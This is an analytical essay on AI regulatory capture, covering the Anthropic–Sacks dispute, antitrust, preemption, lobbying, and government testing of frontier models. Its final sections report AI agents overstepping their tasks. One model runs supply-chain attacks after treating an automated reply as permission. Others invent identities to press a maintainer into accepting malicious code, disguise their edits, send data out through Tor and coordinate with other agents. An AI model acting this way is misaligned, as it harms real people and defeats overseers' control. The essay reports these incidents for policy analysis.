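The accusation is older than any of these laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear that AI would cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was releasing open models at the time, so it also had a stake in the dispute.

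Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued more generally in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of model development would concentrate power in the few organisations permitted to build strong models. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI instead. His concern would remain even if every company executive had good intentions, because it is about who ends up with the power. His argument is strongest against licensing, which the state laws of 2025 and 2026 don't require. By 2025 academics were also writing about the link between safety and capture, as in Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*.

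In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei replied publicly that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that regulation threatens start-ups, though only for SB 53. The point about customers is less convincing, because Anthropic could want start-ups to build products on Claude and still prefer an entry barrier that keeps them from training rival models.

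In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that companies must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and for governments to seek agreements with China. He acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

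Sacks answered in a post on 13 September, quoted in Townhall (2026), that if the two leading companies wanted to slow down, they should "go ahead". He told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, a cartel, or an approval process that would supersede product liability. He denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was independent. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI had selfish reasons to be careful, since they could owe enormous damages after a serious cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models. He wrote that slowing down only in return for the regulation they preferred would look like blackmail.

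Sacks was right that a company can slow down without a new law, and Anthropic then did so to some extent. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. The company also barred newly trained frontier models from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, which undermine the claim that it would act only if rivals were forced to follow.

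But Sacks also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly, and later events have weakened that claim. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Google kept going while Anthropic waited, and Amodei's argument for a law depends on this possibility. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises his view that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of waiting but removes only its own share of the danger.

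OhmyNews finds the timing of Amodei's second essay suspicious because he asked everybody to slow down just as Google's models were catching up with Claude. But an executive who feared AI would ask for the same law as one who wanted to hold back a competitor. His motives would matter less if legislators could judge the proposal on its merits.

### Would a coordinated slowdown be a cartel?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic can legally decide on its own to wait until January to train its next model, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to wait together, they have agreed to limit what they offer their customers. That agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

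In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. According to The American Conservative, he wants a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

The magazine explains why companies might like such a waiver for selfish reasons. Each spends vast sums on training because it fears that a rival will overtake it. If they all agreed to spend less, each would save money and keep its place. The magazine compares this to railways that once lobbied for a law requiring them to publish their rates, which let cartel members see who was secretly cutting prices. Embedded evaluators could similarly confirm that no company was training faster than it had promised.

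There is a real risk that AI safety rules will protect the largest companies, but it depends on what the companies agree on and who sees the evidence. Customers lose nothing if two companies tell each other how an agent escaped from a test environment, but they may wait longer and pay more if the companies agree on release dates. An antitrust waiver could allow companies to share safety incidents while forbidding agreements on release dates. Evaluators could also report to a public body instead of to rival companies, so that the companies would have no easy way to check on each other.

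Legislators could avoid most of the problem by setting any speed limit themselves, because companies that obey a public rule don't need to agree on one in private. Sacks objects to this as well, since it would require a regulator, which he predicts would be slow and captured. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says a lot about keeping AI under control but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

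Sacks's alternative relies on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. This has an advantage over audits, which Townhall describes in a column by the commentator Erick Erickson. An audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does, so a small company with few users faces less of it. (Erickson says that Claude wrote most of the column, including its conclusion that Anthropic seems to be engaged in regulatory capture. This is less of a confession than it sounds, since Erickson had asked it to pull the threads together.)

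Liability works badly for the largest disasters, however, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $50 billion. If its developer is worth $500 billion, the developer's expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A small developer has even less to lose. Liability can therefore replace safety rules much more easily for ordinary harms than for catastrophes.

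### Preemption and liability

If Anthropic's real aim were to protect itself, it would probably ask for two things in return for accepting federal rules. The first would be preemption, which would free it from stricter state laws, and the second would be protection from lawsuits for companies that followed the rules. Sacks suspected the second when he complained about an approval process that supersedes product liability.

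Amodei rejected broad preemption and liability shields in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In passages that the blog thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also says that a developer that fails to take reasonable care should be liable if someone is hurt, even if it obeyed AI legislation and passed every required test.

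This answers the charge about liability well, although Amodei defends only the milder, fault-based kind, in which a claimant has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, a claimant only has to show that a defective product caused the harm. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

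Amodei's answer on preemption is less consistent with what his company had been doing. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic's October draft would have displaced the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the ground that it might cause a catastrophe. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should not displace state law without a rigorous federal regime. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, complained that the draft fell short of that standard (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

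Anthropic conceded some points. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as writing that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the draft preserved liability under state common law. Cimino promised to revise the wording so that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Amodei's essay six weeks later went further in the same direction. It is hard to tell from outside whether he had always held this view or adopted it after seeing how badly the draft was received.

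Letting states go further also raises the barrier to entry slightly, because companies need more lawyers to comply with fifty different sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. Large companies usually dislike a patchwork of state laws too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that federal rules tend to pass when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than a single federal one. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals might welcome the patchwork, but one that wanted light regulation for itself would prefer a weak federal law that displaced all the others. Anthropic's draft looked closer to the weak federal law. If states copy California's exemption, the patchwork will affect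 few small developers, but states may well not copy it in laws on subjects such as child safety.

### Did the leaders shape the rules?

Anthropic wrote an AI safety bill, showed it to congressional offices, and spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It also supported all three state laws. The third premise is therefore true if it means only that a leading company sought safety rules. That alone doesn't amount to capture, and the draft bill has not become law.

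The draft's contents don't fit the entry-barrier explanation very well either. A company that wanted auditing to exclude its rivals would make it expensive, for instance by allowing only a few licensed firms to do it, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a prediction by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, that these evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, small developers could buy cheap audits as easily as large ones. His view that the audits might be nearly worthless is hard to fully reconcile with Sacks's view that the draft would crush start-ups.

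Other critics accept that Anthropic has too much influence and still want regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the company now winning it help set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. For these writers, the third premise is a reason for somebody else to write the rules. Some legislators want rules that the leading companies would hate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

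### Is the safety worth the lost competition?

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how much the rules would reduce the risk. It is easier to work out how large a reduction would justify their cost. Suppose a law costs ten developers $10 million a year each, and weaker competition costs customers another $1 billion a year through higher prices and slower progress. If the law is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, it covers its total cost of $1.1 billion a year if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.11 percentage points, or about one in 900.

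Someone who shares Amodei's fears will think that a good testing law could easily achieve this. Sacks could reasonably doubt it. He said in 2025 that worries about uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate but that people were hyping them beyond the evidence, though he conceded in his September post that he didn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories. The two sides disagree mostly about how large the danger is and whether particular tests reduce it, so calling the law "capture" doesn't resolve the dispute. Even a serious danger doesn't justify a test that fails to reduce it.

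Whether the safety benefit outweighs the harm to competition also depends on the type of rule. A duty to publish a safety plan and report incidents costs little and keeps few competitors out, so even a modest gain in safety would justify it. A licence that takes a year to obtain could do far more harm to competition, so its supporters should have to show a larger benefit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much closer to the first type. On present evidence, the argument that safety rules keep competitors out is weak against these two laws, but stronger against licensing or a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with costly audits.

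Governments could also make the first premise less true by tying what each developer pays for testing to its revenue. If a public body ran the required tests and charged each developer 0.02% of its revenue, the company earning $50 billion would still pay $10 million, but the company earning $500 million would pay $100,000 and the one earning $20 million would pay $4,000. Small developers would still lose time waiting for the results, and the public body would need people who know how to test a frontier model.

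## How companies weaken, delay or steer AI rules

The entry-barrier argument predicts that leading developers will seek strict safety rules, while the theory of corrosive capture predicts that companies will resist them, leaving the public with too little regulation.

The kind of rule a company prefers depends on what the rule is worth to it. A company gains from a rule that keeps rivals out only if the rule adds more to its yearly profit than compliance costs. For a taxi owner in a city that limits the number of taxis, the added profit may be most of her income, and the cost is a licence fee. The added profit is probably much smaller for a frontier developer, because the price of training a model already keeps most rivals out. If a testing rule would protect $5 million of a developer's profit and cost it $10 million, the developer will want the rule removed or made cheaper.

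### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and was asked which ones mattered in AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms. The numbers below show in how many interviews a mechanism was identified as important, where the study gives a count.

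| Kind of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (13), procedural obstruction (1) |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts (4), private threats (0), revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting (15), information management (9), information overload (1) |
| Culture | Status (7), group identity, relationship networks |
| Indirect influence | Academic capture (10), media capture (7), capture of private regulators, public relations |

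Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about and how they see them. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, and held workshops on which AI risks deserve attention. They also announced voluntary safety commitments, which some interviewees thought had become the starting point for legislation.

Advocacy covers lobbying, including private meetings and dinners. Academic capture works through research grants and through computing power that universities can't afford. One interviewee pointed out that a company doesn't need to change any professor's mind, because it can support professors who already agree with it. Information management means choosing what to tell officials. One example was OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

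The interviewees mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some public goals over others. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing threshold. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that the idea of regulatory entry barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions. Another reasoned that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a fair point in early 2024 that no longer holds.

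The former congressional staffer suggested that a company might want a bit of both. A large developer could support a law that requires exactly what the company already does. The law would cost it almost nothing and force competitors to catch up, and it might prevent a stricter law.

Interviews like these can show what informed people worry about, but not whether the influence worked. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, yet one large donation could change more votes than a dozen workshops. The sample was not random and left out the companies' side, and a ready-made list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The interviewees also proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might well have disagreed about whether a particular law was too weak. Most did not believe American AI policy had been captured at that point.

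### Rules for somebody else

A company can also steer a rule towards other companies. Some interviewees said developers encouraged lawmakers to regulate the businesses that use AI models instead of those that build them. In 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, advised a Senate subcommittee to make rules for specific uses of AI rather than for "the technology itself".

That makes sense for many harms, since a hospital knows far more than a developer about how its doctors use a model. It makes less sense for dangers that come from the model itself, because a hospital can't easily find out whether its scheduling assistant is also capable of breaking into a power station.

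*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine how safety rules affect an AI developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make its technology, and the specialist builds on the result. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, perhaps because the developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist will have to do it. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance together, since each company can then count on the other.

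The result shows how a rule could fail, but it doesn't show that any actual law has failed this way. Even so, lawmakers shouldn't assume that a weak rule for users of AI is better than no rule.

### Comments, hearings and news reports

Public comments on proposed rules are a natural place to check whether companies practise information capture by flooding agencies with technical material.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates and very short comments reduced the set from 13,698 to 2,664, and language models then extracted the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about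 eight times as often as businesses did.

Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of all such citations, 10 were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. Their evidence is useful but covers only part of the theory. A long technical submission with no footnotes can still overwhelm an agency, and a company that reports its own costs doesn't need to cite anybody. Companies can also save their best arguments for private meetings. Many of the proposals haven't led to regulation, so nobody could test whether the comments changed anything.

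Companies have a more visible advantage in Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing American values against China.

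Her best example is about AI's benefits. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

Another of Leach's examples is less convincing. William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach also gives inconsistent figures for the witnesses, writing that the industry supplied 10 of 16 participants but also that 21 people testified.

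Legislators can repeat an industry's optimism without supporting the policy it wants. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence. Congress didn't pass the proposal, but we can't tell from the hearings whether the industry's three ideas were the reason.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

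These numbers are a poor guide to how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure that. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had selected by subject. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles, which came from a systematic search. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The list of mechanisms also includes "playing victim", defined as public complaints about unfair rules, so a company's complaint about a truly unfair rule would count towards the total even if the government ignored it.

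### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use safety research to argue against safety laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this works with evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Developers promise to adopt stronger safeguards if a test shows a dangerous ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. But when legislators propose binding rules, developers point out that the science of testing is still young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic argued that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

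A developer can't reasonably claim both that tests of its models are too unreliable to put in a law and that they make a law unnecessary, because a voluntary promise that relies on weak tests is weak too. A test can, however, be good enough to guide a company's engineers and still be too crude to write into a statute that will last ten years. Legislators could therefore require developers to test their models and publish the results, and let an agency choose and update the tests.

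Yew and Judge do not claim that these safety measures are ineffective. Their evidence is mostly companies' own writing, which shows how companies argue but not why they make those arguments or whether the arguments work. For instance, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act partly exempts it, but others had asked for this too.

The argument about timing mattered most in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes large parts of the industry for fighting even this narrow bill after working closely with the federal government on voluntary testing. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has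 neither requirement.

This may have been corrosive capture, since the companies wanted a weaker law and got one. But some academics also opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic, which had criticised an early version, eventually said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Proving capture would require showing that SB 1047 would have done more good than SB 53 and that Newsom would have signed it if the industry had not opposed it.

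### Lobbyists and campaign money

Companies have paid for rapid growth in AI lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85% of them. In Brussels that year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

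In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and taxes. These totals indicate how much effort companies put into lobbying, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. A developer's total could include lobbying for a safety law as well as for cheaper electricity.

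The AI industry has committed larger sums to election campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments, The Wall Street Journal reported. The committee supports candidates who favour light, national rules for AI. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

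Based on those opening sums, the side that wants lighter rules had at least five times as much money. But frontier developers or their executives funded both sides, so the industry had no single position.

Election results are an unreliable measure of what this money achieves. A committee that supports candidates who were going to win anyway will look more powerful than it is. The results may also not show its greatest success. If it spends $2 million against one legislator who sponsored an AI bill, twenty others may quietly decide not to sponsor one. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a threat to spend money can work before anyone spends it. When Andreessen Horowitz said in 2023 that it would oppose candidates who threatened America's technological future, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

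### The fight over state laws

The most direct attempt to prevent AI rules has been the campaign to stop American states from making them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Critics of the ban objected that Congress had nothing to put in its place. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* called for a plan led by the public instead of AI companies, with testing before release, limits on the reuse of personal data, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

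After Congress refused to limit state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. His December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws on the list, and called for a federal law that would displace many state rules.

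A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, though Congress can override them and courts can strike them down. Birhane and colleagues therefore overstate the order when they describe it as a ban on state AI regulation. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in 2026 despite the order. But federal pressure can discourage a state from legislating, and Utah's bill died after the White House objected to it.

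Displacing state laws isn't always capture. If Congress replaced three state transparency laws with one national law that also required independent testing, the public could be safer and companies would have less paperwork. If it blocked the state laws without replacing them, companies would save the cost of compliance and the public would lose whatever protection the laws gave. Critics thought Anthropic's leaked draft came too close to doing this.

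Supporters of preemption often add that the United States shouldn't slow down while China catches up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this fear leads each country to give up safeguards because the other might, and that AI's security dangers call for stronger rules. Competition with China is a reason to drop some rules but not others. Delaying every release by six months might well help a Chinese rival, but requiring companies to guard model parameters against theft would hinder one, since China is one of the most likely places for a stolen model to end up.

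On 11 February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Earlier that day the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Verfassungsblog (2025) found the timing troubling. The speech is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission would have had only hours to rewrite its annual programme. Earlier American pressure or lobbying by companies could have influenced the decision, but the sequence of events doesn't show that.

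Weakening a rule that protects the public can also favour the largest companies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* criticises a proposal to let companies use sensitive personal data to train AI systems if they have "appropriate" safeguards. It argues that small companies would struggle to document what counts as appropriate, while the dominant ones could process such data on a huge scale.

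### Who makes the accusation of capture

People who accuse others of regulatory capture often have something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would save money if there were fewer rules. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its rivals, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some in the industry who make the accusation, including Andreessen Horowitz, Delangue and LeCun. Advocacy groups that accuse companies of weakening the rules also have an interest, since they raise money to oppose those companies, though the sums are far smaller.

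An accusation of regulatory capture can be an effective lobbying tool, because it lets a company oppose a rule in the name of the public. Wei and colleagues warn that premature accusations can be counterproductive. They cite L. Adler, who argued in a study of Boston's taxi trade that talk of regulatory capture helped make deregulation look legitimate. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber gained from deregulation, though the old rules may indeed have protected taxi owners at their passengers' expense.

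An accuser's interest is a reason to give the accusation less weight, but it isn't evidence that the accusation is false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule would serve large companies at the public's expense, and an investor then says it would. If he would have said so whether or not it was true, you should still think the chance is 30%. If he makes such accusations 90% of the time when they are true and 60% of the time when they are false, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, and the chance is now about 39%.

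Some of the arguments are also sound regardless of who makes them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could gain great influence over a central regulator without corruption. It adds that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, teachers, doctors and the media, who might try to use the regulator to protect their jobs. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

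These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but weaker reasons to do without one. A company that could capture an agency with two hundred specialists could probably influence a committee more easily if its members each have one aide for all of technology policy.

Legislators can test an accusation of capture by asking which clause would harm the public and whether the accuser would support the bill without it. Suppose an investor in small AI companies says a bill's audit requirement would help only the largest developers. If he would accept the bill with an exemption for small companies, the legislators can consider adding one. If he would still oppose it, they should ask for his other reasons, which may be good, rather than treat the audit clause as his real objection.

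## What government understanding requires

Legislators can't tell whether a clause in an AI bill would protect the public or only the companies that asked for it unless they know something about the systems it covers. Government understanding is a government's ability to learn what frontier AI can do and how developers handle it, and to judge what that means. It has four parts:

1. Officials can see the relevant facts.
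2. They have the expertise to interpret them.
3. They can check them without relying on the company's word.
4. The facts reach someone with the power to act, while acting is still useful.

A government can lack any one of these while having the others. In 2025, for example, the American testing centre then called CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents to take control of the computers the agent was using, which worked about half the time. A less skilled team with the same access might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

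Suppose each of the four parts works 80% of the time, independently of the others. A warning then gets through 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. If three parts work 90% of the time and one works 40%, a warning gets through about 29% of the time. Making the three better parts perfect would raise that only to 40%. A government that already receives plenty of facts may therefore gain little from receiving more.

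### Testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test closed models only because developers let it. OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and the American centre as voluntary. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the institute a "trusted testing partner", a status that lets it switch off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. Its tests therefore show what a model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. But the developer decides whether the institute gets a model, which version, and when. OpenAI later gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra, despite the reports in September that it would be shut out.

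In April, Anthropic made claims about Mythos Preview's hacking skills that would be alarming if true, but that could also help promote the model even if they were false. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments thought they needed independent verification. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models.

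The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of data. No model had completed any expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

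AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The sample was also very small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, an institute that wasn't selling the model had now given ministers evidence of a real advance.

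The evidence was soon out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second network that its predecessor could not.

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why officials should check a developer's account even if it is honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, both models attempted extremely hard hacking problems and could take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding test equipment, which they were not supposed to do. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

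AISI instead gave the models a task in a simulated environment and recorded whether they tampered with software outside the task's scope, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

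The two results are compatible. OpenAI had cautioned that its test covered only two planted services. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and thought Astra might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But officials who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected the new model to overstep less often than the old one, and in AISI's simulation it overstepped more than four times as often.

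On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that took five months to build and had no deliberate way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Sol failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines. Its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

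AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) nonetheless quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That describes the models' skill fairly, because a larger budget or a human helper could improve their results, but it describes the danger to a real company less well, since the company may have a security team and shouldn't give attackers such a shortcut. But many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, as Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

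The findings reached people who could use them. Burnham received them before his speech on AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and the NCSC warned organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. But OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks earlier. The company said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. AISI can't block a release, so an earlier result could at most have given ministers an argument to put to OpenAI.

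### The 122 runs of July

In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models, to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

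In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it had never seen models try to manipulate real people in this way.

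A government tester can evidently create the danger it is looking for. In some runs of an AISI exercise, faulty instructions led agents to believe they couldn't finish the task without going beyond its scope. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the exercise live. Its security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped everything within an hour. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber filters had attacked real targets.

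The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and both had published accounts by the next day. After this and a similar incident at a private testing company, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Stricter terms may well be sensible, and AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. But if a developer sets the terms, a government's mistake can reduce what the government is later allowed to see.

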